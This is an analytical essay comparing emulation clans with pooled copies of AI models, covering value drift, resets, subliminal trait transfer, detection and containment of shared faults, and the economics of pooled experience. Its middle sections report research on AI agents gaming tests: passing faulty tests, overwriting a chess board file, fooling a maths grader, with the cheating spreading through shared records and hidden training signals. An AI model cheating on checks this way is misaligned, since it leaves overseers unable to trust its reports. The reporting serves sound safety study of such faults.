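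Emulations could also build trust in a way that people can't. Suppose the shipping lawyer wants to convince the hospital lawyer that a settlement is fair, but the documents that prove it are secret. Each makes a spur, and both spurs go into what Hanson calls a "safe", a sealed system that releases only a yes or no. Inside, the shipping lawyer's spur shows the documents to the hospital lawyer's spur. The hospital lawyer then learns only whether she would agree if she had seen them.

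### How divergence strains a clan

After a year apart, the lawyers have different clients and colleagues, and after ten they may have different friends and politics too. Hanson leaves open whether copies lose their sense of shared identity gradually or at some definite point. He thinks most ems will feel secure in their clan and put more effort into identifying with their job and their team. He also expects newly copied teams to develop their own cultures quickly. An em's closest colleagues may then mostly come from other clans.

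Members of a clan are also natural competitors, because they are all qualified for the same jobs. If the shipping company wants to promote one lawyer to run its legal department, 1,000 almost equally good candidates can apply. The stakes are higher when the clan chooses which lawyer to copy. Hanson expects clans to protect their unity by keeping members from arguing or competing with one another. That would be difficult for a clan of lawyers, because their clients sometimes sue each other.

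Loyalty within a clan can harm outsiders. A lawyer who hires staff for the hospital might choose a copy of herself over a better candidate from another clan, and an expert who checks a copy's work might overlook its faults. Hanson thinks such nepotism would be a worse problem for ems than family nepotism is for people, and that it would make ems rely less on professional experts. He also expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of firms and cities, with high lobbying costs. Within a clan, copies who separated last month might side with each other against those who separated twenty years ago.

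In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that industrial economies had to weaken the family clans that farming societies relied on heavily, because industry needs people who will move to new cities, change jobs and deal fairly with strangers. The gain in flexibility and specialization outweighed the loss of cooperation. He therefore expects em firms and cities to watch for clan nepotism and to avoid depending too much on any one clan.

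### Resetting copies before they drift

Shulman imagines a much closer kind of clan, which he calls a superorganism. Its members share the same aims and will sacrifice themselves for them. The clan first saves the state of one emulation. It then runs copies of her through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspects the software directly, until it has a clear picture of her loyalties. Every later copy from that saved state starts with the same loyalties. Each one works briefly and then accepts deletion, and a fresh copy replaces her before experience can change her values.

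Shulman thinks such a clan could do things that would otherwise need a court. For example, after paying for an expensive training program, it could limit the number of trained copies to make a profit, because no member would want to sell extra copies on the side. A government could staff its police and army from one saved state without fearing disloyalty. Two governments that distrusted each other could enforce a treaty with joint teams of inspectors, and reset the inspectors regularly so that they took no military secrets home. Shulman recognizes that the same methods could make a totalitarian government permanent.

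All of this depends on emulations accepting deletion. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third believed or leaned toward believing that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman notes that deletion is a different case, because a deleted copy is survived by her siblings and not by a successor with all her memories. But he adds that some people would accept deletion even if they thought of it as death, as a soldier may accept death for her country. Competition would also favor emulations who accept it. If wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a slightly more productive group can outbid the others for the computers they need to exist.

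*Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason, questions Hanson's expectation that copies and spurs won't resist being ended. It points out that each would be a fully aware mind with its own identity, and that ending them could cause huge conflict. Competition might remove unwilling emulations over time, but only after a great many had been deleted or had fought back.

### Hanson's replies

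In his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson mainly objects that the plan would greatly reduce innovation. A copy who exists only briefly has little time to adapt to her task, and any adaptation is lost with her. He also worries about using one average copy for work that suits specialists.

He also doubts that a clan could keep its members' values fixed while everything else about them changed. To him, Shulman seems to treat values as a small file that a mind can store separately from its skills and knowledge. In a large system whose parts adapt to different circumstances, values may change along with everything else, and finding and correcting the changes could take a lot of work. Evolution has already adapted people to loyal teams, so making emulations even more loyal would probably make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly.

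The benefits may also be smaller than Shulman thinks. Two lawyers who both want only what is best for the clan can still make contradictory offers to the same opponent if neither knows what the other is doing. And Hanson thinks contracts, property rights and trade would secure most of the gains more cheaply. Before making a copy, for example, an em could agree that the copy will start with a certain amount of money and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Clans need property rights anyway, to protect their members from theft and enslavement by other clans, and applying the same rules inside a clan would cost little more. He concludes that Shulman has shown at most that organizations of emulations would be somewhat larger than today's, not that one would take over a civilization.

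Contracts work best when somebody can check whether the parties have kept them. It is easy to verify that a copy has run out of money, but very hard to verify that a guard has never considered selling a password. Shulman's resets therefore make most sense for guards and inspectors, whose work requires trust and little learning. Hanson's objections are stronger for contract lawyers. A shipping lawyer is valuable because of what she has learned about her client, and a clan that resets her every week would keep erasing that knowledge.

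### Learning or staying alike

A clan that can't merge its members has to give up either some of what they learn or some of their likeness. These are its main choices for the 1,000 lawyers:

| What the clan does | New experience per lawyer after a year | Experience the clan keeps | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets all the lawyers go on working | One year, different for each | 1,000 years | Falls all year |
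| Resets everyone to the first saved state each week | At most a week | None | Stays high |
| Replaces everyone with copies of one lawyer at the end of the year | One year, the same for all | One year | Falls all year, then returns |

The last choice seems a reasonable compromise, but 999 lawyers have to end or retire, and their clients lose lawyers who know them. There is also a risk that the lawyer the clan copies became dishonest during her year with the shipping company, in which case all 1,000 lawyers will be dishonest. The clan can test her first, as Shulman proposes, but she will know that her copies will fill the whole clan if she passes.

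Merging would avoid the choice, since one lawyer could take in all 1,000 years of experience and the clan could then copy her. Sotala and Valpola think it would also remove problems of trust. Members of a group often leave the hard work to others, and allies can betray each other, but two minds can't cheat each other once they have become one. They suggest that competition might therefore favor minds that are willing to merge.

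Sotala and Valpola's argument starts from how quickly selection could act on emulations. A highly paid lawyer may have no children while someone on the minimum wage has three, but an emulation who earns more can buy the hardware for more copies of himself. If the best worker in a profession is a tenth of a percent better than the second best and lets anyone copy him, every employer might choose him, which could give him millions of times as many copies. If merging brought even a small advantage at work, minds that didn't care about keeping a separate identity might come to dominate in the same way. Sotala and Valpola compare such minds to bacteria, which take useful genes from one another and have no genetic identity to protect. They doubt that a ban on merging would work if the advantages were great and the law hard to enforce.

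This selection can't begin until merging works, and the technical barriers are considerable. Until then, competition would favor the willingness to be copied and deleted that Shulman describes. If Hanson is right that a merged em would have the fragility of both originals, employers might even prefer minds that had never merged.

### What pooling changes

Retraining a model on pooled records also lets its copies learn and stay alike, because every copy gets the same new lessons. However, current methods keep only part of the copies' experience.

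An instance is in some ways like a member of Shulman's superorganism. It starts from a saved state and works for a short time, then a fresh copy from the same state replaces it. The difference is that the developer can update the saved state with what earlier copies learned. This keeps the copies alike, but the model can still change over time. The checkpoint released in December may have worse values than January's, and all the instances would then change together.

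Some differences remain. Two versions of a model may be in use at once if a developer releases a new checkpoint gradually or a client keeps the old one. Versions that a developer fine-tunes for the shipping company and the hospital diverge during training. Instances with identical weights can also work for opposing sides because their contexts contain different instructions, but this difference usually ends with the conversation.

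Much of clan life has no counterpart among AI instances that don't have separate careers. They have no joint savings to invest, no seniority to defend, and no close and distant relatives to choose between. They don't compete to be the one whose year of experience is kept, and nobody has to persuade the others to retire. An instance may still judge another's work poorly, probably because the same weights lead both to make the same mistake. If developers gave instances private notes that lasted for years, some features of clan life might appear. An instance with ten years of notes about one client would have something like a career, and it would be harder to replace with another instance.

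Reputation matters even more for a model than for a clan, because when one instance gives bad advice, every client has reason to think their own instance would have done the same in that situation.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers who pool experience usually check the records for bad lessons before training on them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from records that contain no sign of it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers and separators, then train a student model on 10,000 of the rest. The student never receives the instruction about cats, but when asked for its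 favorite animal, it answers "cat" far more often than it did before training.

A made-up model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this could happen. Its liking for cats is *a*, the number it tends to write is *a* + *b*, and both weights start at zero. A teacher has *a* raised to 1, so it likes cats and writes 1 instead of 0. A student that starts from the original weights learns to write 1. Raising *a* and raising *b* reduce its error equally fast, so gradient descent raises each to 0.5, and the student ends up with half the teacher's liking for cats. In a model from another family, the number might depend on *b* and a third weight, *c*, so learning to write 1 would leave *a* unchanged.

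Cloud and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. A preference for owls passed between two copies of one model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. For example, a Qwen student named tigers 8.4% of the time before training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers, and 2.6% of the time afterwards.

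But a shared ancestor isn't strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports thousands of small experiments with Pythia models, most with 160 million weights. It compares each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
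|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gain is how much more likely the student becomes to name the teacher's animal. The trait can pass between unrelated models, but the effect is usually tiny compared with the effect between copies.

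*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested traits that, unlike an animal preference, might be harmful. In one experiment, a model played chess against a program so strong that the model could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the file that stores the board. The researchers altered a teacher's internal signals so that it tried to cheat in every game, then trained students on 100,000 number sequences from this teacher. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that hadn't been made to cheat.

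In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. Useful skills can pass in the same way. When a teacher was good at counting letters, training on its answers to unrelated questions raised its students' letter-counting scores from 27.3% to 59.8%.

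It is unclear how often this would happen outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments, it depended on the size of the adapter that held the student's changes, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues found it even after training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. They also found it with on-policy distillation, which needed fewer training steps to pass on the trait. Many developers now use that method to combine specialists descended from one checkpoint, which is close to the best condition for passing on hidden traits.

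Subliminal learning works through the weights. The danger for pooling is that it could spread a trait from some instances to others that lack it. Suppose a supplier instructs its instances to favor its products, and the developer trains the next checkpoint on their routine letters after removing every mention of the products. Some of the preference might still reach all 1,000 clients. The effect should be weaker than in these experiments, where the students mostly learned from a single biased teacher, because the letters would be a small part of a large pool.

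### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Faults can also spread while the weights stay fixed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them instances of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to write special code to pass the test, and to stop and report any task they couldn't complete. Passing the faulty test counted as cheating.

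When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read a file of one another's earlier work, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the file was empty. A follow-up experiment traced the increase to a sentence in the instructions telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

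Vaid's results suggest that agents took the word "accepted" as permission and also learned a method that worked. When a line in the file reported that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an instance of the same model reviewed the work and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the file also cheated.

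Agents could keep cheating after the task changed. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, which came with an empty file, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had also come with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared once the earlier conversation was removed.

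Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. This time nothing was marked as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Warnings worked less well if they came after the cheat was marked as accepted. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted.

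This is the context route, and it doesn't require shared weights. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested copied cheats that had been accepted, as did two small models from other companies, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Shared weights still matter, because they make a whole team susceptible or resistant at once.

Something similar happened in a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematics problems. According to Import AI (2026), they had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to pass the grader on the other 34. Vaid notes that some agents reported the cheating but had no means of stopping it.

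If a developer trained on the accepted work, a fault in the context could pass into the weights. Composer's reward hacks began with a flawed score, and a file full of accepted cheats would give training another flawed score. Vaid calls it an open problem whether training on accepted cheats would do lasting damage.

### Finding, containing and undoing the damage

Suppose each emulated lawyer has a 1% chance of becoming dishonest during the year, independently of the others, and each year's checkpoint has a 1% chance of an equally bad fault. On average, ten of the 1,000 clients are badly served in either case. But the clan will nearly always have a few dishonest lawyers and rarely more than 20, while the model will serve all the clients well in 99 years out of 100 and all of them badly in the remaining year.

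A second opinion also helps less with a model. If a client asks three emulated lawyers to check a contract and follows the majority, two or more of them will be dishonest only about 0.03% of the time. With three instances of one model, the figure is still 1%. Real emulations would fall in between, because copies of one person share her weaknesses and may react to the same temptation in the same way. Real instances may also be less alike than the 1% figure implies. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer that caught nearly every cheat had the same weights as agents that went on to copy one, so an instance given a different job can be a useful check.

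**Detection** takes less work when all copies share one model. A clan has to examine each of its 1,000 lawyers, and again the next year, while a developer can run all its tests on one set of weights. A fault that appears in one task in 10,000 would show up in a test of 1,000 tasks only about 10% of the time, but almost always in a test of 100,000. But the tests have to include contexts that bring out the fault. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student named wolves 50.4% of the time when its instructions matched those it had trained with, but only 12.9% of the time with no instructions, close to the original model's 8.9%. Testing Vaid's agents one at a time would also have missed most of their cheating.

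Hidden traits are harder to test for, because the developer may not know what to look for. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a student sometimes picks up a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. Reading the training data wouldn't help either, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports identifying such traits from the changes to the student's weights. In a clan, by contrast, a lawyer who has drifted may stand out because her 999 copies behave differently, but nobody can identify the change from her synapses.

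Faults are easier to contain in a clan of emulations than in copies of an AI model that share a checkpoint. A dishonest shipping lawyer can harm the shipping company and perhaps persuade a few of her copies to join her, but the copy who works for the hospital doesn't become dishonest overnight. A faulty checkpoint affects every client who receives it, so developers can limit the damage by giving a new checkpoint to a few clients first. For faults that spread through the context, Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach a team before the work is accepted. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that when one instance goes wrong in its context, others are likely to follow, and recommends monitoring a group of agents with a different model, ideally from another family.

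Shared faults are much easier to reverse than drift in separate copies, once someone notices them. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o for all its users in about a day. If the fault is in the context, a developer can delete the shared file and start new conversations. The clan could restore the dishonest lawyer from an archive copy, but it would have to restore every drifted lawyer separately, and each would lose everything she had learned since the copy was made. If emulations are people, restoring one would also end someone who might not consent. But restoring a model's checkpoint may not remove a fault that entered the weights slowly, because the older versions may already have it.

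A developer can probably handle most ordinary faults better than a clan can, because one thorough test and one saved file can protect 1,000 clients. Drift is safer when a fault is hard to notice and does its damage quickly, because some of the lawyers probably won't have the fault. A developer can get part of that protection by using a second model from another family to check the first.

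## Who profits from pooled experience

Once an emulation or a model is trained, another copy costs little more than the hardware to run it, so somebody will keep making copies as long as the next one pays for itself. Each copy brings in money, through wages for an emulation or customer fees for a model, but a model's copy may also leave records that improve every other copy.

### What the next copy earns

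In Hanson's 1994 essay, a contract lawyer agrees to be copied whenever she expects the copy to find life worth living, so she may agree even if the copy starts in debt. A lender pays for the new brain and body, and the copy repays the loan from her wages. Lawyers who reason this way keep copying themselves until wages fall close to the lowest that any of them will accept. A few willing lawyers are enough, since each can make any number of copies. More contract lawyers would then be working than before, but many of the earlier ones would have lost their jobs.

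Clients get most of the gain in that case, because they pay little more than the cost of the hardware. A clan can keep more by limiting its copies. Suppose the hardware costs $1 an hour, and clients would pay $3 an hour per copy if 1,000 copies were available but only $1.20 if there were 2,000. The clan makes a profit of $2,000 an hour with 1,000 copies and $400 with 2,000, so it should stop at 1,000, unless another clan would supply equally good lawyers to meet the remaining demand.

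Developers face similar competition. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, push prices toward the cost of running a model while developers' fixed costs remain enormous. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, reports that open models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. But many customers are evidently still willing to pay more. OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from dozens of developers, reports in *State of AI 2026* (2026) that closed models still receive nearly three-quarters of the money spent through it.

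Pooling gives a developer another reason to run more copies. Suppose 1,000 legal instances each cost $2,000 a year to run, and 1% of their experience is new. If each doubling of experience cuts the time per task by 20%, as in the earlier examples, the records from one more instance would save about $270 across the group in the following year. A developer that kept the savings could charge that instance's customer about $270 less than the instance cost to run and still break even.

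| Instances already running | Saving next year from one more instance's records |
|---|---|
| 10 | $57 |
| 1,000 | $270 |
| 100,000 | $70 |

A small developer gains little from pooling because it has few instances to use each lesson. A very large developer also gains little, since its model has already learned so much. The last figure is probably still too high, because the share of experience that is new should fall as the number of instances grows.

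An emulation clan might let one of its 1,000 lawyers work at a loss for a year if it planned to copy her afterward. It would have no such reason to subsidize the other 999, because it couldn't add their experience to hers.

### Buying experience with low prices

Whether a developer should sell below cost also depends on its rivals. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two firms whose products improve as customers use them. Customers choose whichever product offers more value for its price. To win today's customers, each firm is willing to lose up to the difference between its future profits with and without them.

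Suppose an established developer's model has learned enough from past use to be worth $10 a year more to each customer, and it has nothing left to learn. An entrant's model has learned nothing yet, but its training method is better, so after one year of use, learning would add $12 a year to its value. The two are otherwise identical. To win customers in the first year, the entrant has to charge $10 less than a rival that is selling at cost, so it loses $10 on each customer. After that, it earns $2 a year from each. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, those later profits are worth $18 today, which is more than the $10 loss, so the entrant takes the market. If it is worth only 80 cents, the profits are worth $8, and the established developer keeps its customers.

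The firm with less experience can win if it has more to gain from learning. In the basic model, a firm that wins once keeps winning and raises its price as its lead grows. Customers get no more value for their money than the losing firm could offer them. A developer therefore keeps the gain from pooling if its rivals fall behind, but has to pass it on to customers if those rivals keep up.

Hagiu and Wright also consider learning that helps only the customer it came from, as when a thermostat learns one household's habits. This makes the customer less likely to leave, but it doesn't help the firm attract new ones. A firm that learns in both ways is in a stronger position. Even if its product is free and anyone can switch, customers want to join the firm they expect others to choose. They will benefit from what it learns from everyone else, and they would lose their own history if they moved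 later. An AI developer that trains general lessons into its model's weights and keeps a private file on each client would be in this position.

Forcing the leader to share its data wouldn't always help customers. If the entrant expects to receive the data anyway, it has less reason to offer a discount now, so the leader can charge more until the data arrives.

It is hard to tell from prices alone whether developers are buying experience by underpricing their products. OpenRouter's average price per token fell by 84% between early January and late November 2026, but competition, cheaper computing and a shift to open models could explain the drop. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The company therefore doesn't seem to be running its whole business at a loss to collect records, though it could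 still be underpricing particular products.

### One model in every job

In the November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, who leads the AI company SSI, described a superintelligence as an exceptionally fast learner, like a brilliant 15-year-old who could become a programmer or a doctor. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that instances of such a model could learn every job in the economy at the same time and combine what they learned into one model that could do them all. Patel thought this would amount to superintelligence even if the model never improved its own software, and he pointed out that people can't merge their minds in this way.

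When Patel asked whether this would cause an intelligence explosion, Sutskever replied that rapid economic growth is likely, because employers will have strong reasons to use such a worker unless regulation stops them. He wouldn't say how rapid, because the worker would be very efficient but the world is large and different parts of it move at different speeds. He also expects countries with friendlier rules to grow faster.

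Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives a reason to think that superintelligence would need this kind of deployment. For most jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Programming is an exception because code is itself the work. A model can't learn from books about negotiation whether its own offers would succeed, and Reed doubts that it could learn this from simulations, because nobody knows in advance what the other side wants. If he is right, automated AI researchers working only inside a data center couldn't produce a model that was good at everything. Reed warns that he often makes his claims flippantly, and he concedes that reinforcement learning may generalize better than he thinks. His argument implies that pooled experience is more valuable, but also that it can accumulate only as fast as the work gets done.

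Much of that experience would be repetitive. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel himself expected the first 1,000 AI consultants to each learn a lot and the next 1,000 to learn less, and he doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. Suppose a certain kind of dispute arises on average once in every 1,000 years of an instance's work. Then 1,000 instances have a 63% chance of meeting it within a year, and 5,000 have a chance above 99%, so another 995,000 would add almost nothing. But if the dispute arises once in a million years of work, 1,000 instances have only a 0.1% chance of meeting it within a year, while a million have a 63% chance.

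The value of the millionth copy depends on how much rare cases matter. In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright compare recommending movies with driving. A recommendation system can ignore unusual cases, but a car that can't handle a dust storm may not be safe enough to sell. Going from 90% accuracy to 99.99% takes far more driving than reaching 90%, and most of the economic value may come from that improvement. Medicine and scientific research are probably more like driving, whereas drafting standard leases is more like recommending movies.

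More copies can shorten the wait for rare events but not for slow ones, such as a contract dispute that takes three years to arise. Running emulations a thousand times faster wouldn't help either, because clients and courts would still work at human speed.

Patel's claim is convincing if pooling is perfect, because a model that kept everything its instances learned in every job would know far more than any person. But current methods lose much of what the copies learn, and nobody has combined nearly that many specialties. Patel expects developers to reach human-level learning on the job gradually, over another five to ten years, and rivals to copy each advance soon after. On that view, no single developer would suddenly have the only model that learns from every job.

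### Whether the most-used models pull ahead

Patel also noted that earlier supposed advantages, such as having more chatbot users, had done little to reduce competition between AI companies, and he expected that to continue.

The figures for 2026 support him so far. Ramp, which businesses use to pay for their tools, tracks which AI companies its customers pay. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in May, by 41% to 39%, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that by October, 44.8% of businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, which had gained 2.2 points in a month. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least half of those must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that already pays for two models can easily move work from one to the other.

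On OpenRouter, open models' share of tokens rose from 31% to 78% in a year. Demirer and colleagues, who also used OpenRouter's data, found frequent turnover among the leading models and the companies that make them. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they may be less loyal than most AI customers.

These figures show that heavy use hasn't locked customers in, but they are a weak test of pooling because developers don't train on much of the work their models do for businesses. The work is also much narrower than Patel's argument requires. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service's share had risen from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. Even if a developer could train on all of this work, its model would learn mostly about programming.

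Cursor is a better test because it does train on its users' work. SpaceX bought the company in a $60 billion deal (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). That price also covered the product, the staff and the customers, so it doesn't show how much the records alone were worth. In its announcement, Cursor emphasized that the deal would give it access to the world's largest fleet of AI processors, which would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. Even a company with an unusually good supply of experience apparently needed much more computing to make full use of it.

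### Who may use the experience

A developer can pool only the records it has permission to use. Consumers and businesses often get different terms. By default, Anthropic leaves out the work that commercial customers do with its coding tool, so some of the most valuable experience is never pooled.

Companies have good reason to refuse to share their records. In the example with 1,000 legal instances, one more client's records save the group about $270, or about 27 cents per client. If the developer passed on all the savings, the shipping company would get 27 cents for sharing a year of its legal work, and competitors that shared nothing would get the same. Even a small risk of exposing a secret would outweigh that. A developer that wants the records has to pay for them, perhaps with a discount, or make sharing the default and hope that customers don't change the setting.

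A company's risk of exposure can also change if another firm buys the developer after the company has agreed to share. In the weeks before SpaceX's AI unit launched a personal assistant called Grok Bot in August 2026, engineers at Cursor found a potential problem with the assistant's development. Cursor's staff investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*.

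Reed thinks organizations with records of real work have far more bargaining power than they realize. Developers that can't get those records might go into business themselves. A developer that owned a law firm could collect experience from its cases, subject to the firm's duties to clients, without having to persuade another company to share.

The shipping company could instead put its lessons into a private fine-tuned model. If the lessons are mainly useful for its own work, it keeps most of the benefit and its competitors get none. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes how a company that adapts a model gets better at adapting it, because users' reactions show what to change. But much of this knowledge applies only to one family of models, which makes it expensive to move to another. In July 2026, a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organizations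 argued that open weights help customers avoid this lock-in and keep control of what they have built.

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related way for developers to keep some of the gain. As the price of running models falls, profits move to the software around them, including the memory an agent keeps between tasks. If the shipping company has ten years of notes in one developer's product, it may find it hard to switch to another developer even when it owns all the notes.

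However, companies may overestimate the value of the lessons they keep private. T-Tech's own data added less than three points to its model's score on everyday requests. A company with ordinary legal work might lose more by missing improvements from a shared pool than it gains by keeping its records private.

Open models divide the experience further, because thousands of companies can run copies of the same model without sending records to its developer. Low prices encourage them to run more copies, and each company keeps what its copies learn.

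### Stolen lawyers and copied models

A rival may be able to benefit from pooled experience without having the records. Hagiu and Wright point out that competitors can copy an improvement they can see, such as a new feature in a program, much more easily than one hidden inside a company, such as a better way of assigning calls to staff. A model's improvements are partly visible, because anyone who pays for its answers can study them and use them to train another model. The developer can withhold the word probabilities used in the most effective forms of this training, known as distillation, but customers will still see the answers.

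The rival still has to ask the right questions, because a skill appears in the answers only when a question calls for it. Distillation therefore works well for copying skills that everyone knows to look for, but it is a poor way to find rare lessons. Patel suggested that reverse engineering, gossip and hiring one another's researchers may have helped keep any one AI company from getting far ahead of the others.

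Someone who steals the weights gets everything the model has learned so far, including lessons nobody would think to ask about. The thief doesn't get the records those lessons came from or anything the original model learns later. If half of what the model learned from experience goes out of date each year, the stolen copy quickly loses much of its advantage, unless the thief can attract customers and start pooling experience from serving them. *What fully automated firms will look like* argues that this kind of knowledge will matter more once workers are easy to copy. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or clone people with the same skills, but without theft it couldn't get Tesla's driving model or the data from millions of hours of driving behind it.

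When rivals copy a model, prices fall, customers run more instances and the original developer keeps less of the gain. The developer also has less reason to sell below cost to collect experience, since its rivals will soon have part of what it learns. Its owners lose the most, but when an emulation is stolen, the stolen copy is also a victim.

Hanson feared that pirates who stole a single copy of an upload might make millions more, "tortured into working as slaves" in hidden places. He expected uploads to be somewhat paranoid as a result. They might prefer physical bodies with skulls that destroy the brain if someone breaks in, and they might be reluctant to travel over a network without strong encryption.

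The danger grows with the number of copies. If pirates have a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing any given copy in a year, a clan of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of losing at least one, and a clan of 10,000 has a 63% chance. A cautious clan would therefore stop copying before wages fell to the cost of hardware, or spend part of its earnings on guards. The stolen lawyer would bring her clients' secrets and keep learning as she worked. Her captors would pay for her hardware, keep everything she earned, and could undercut the free members of her clan.
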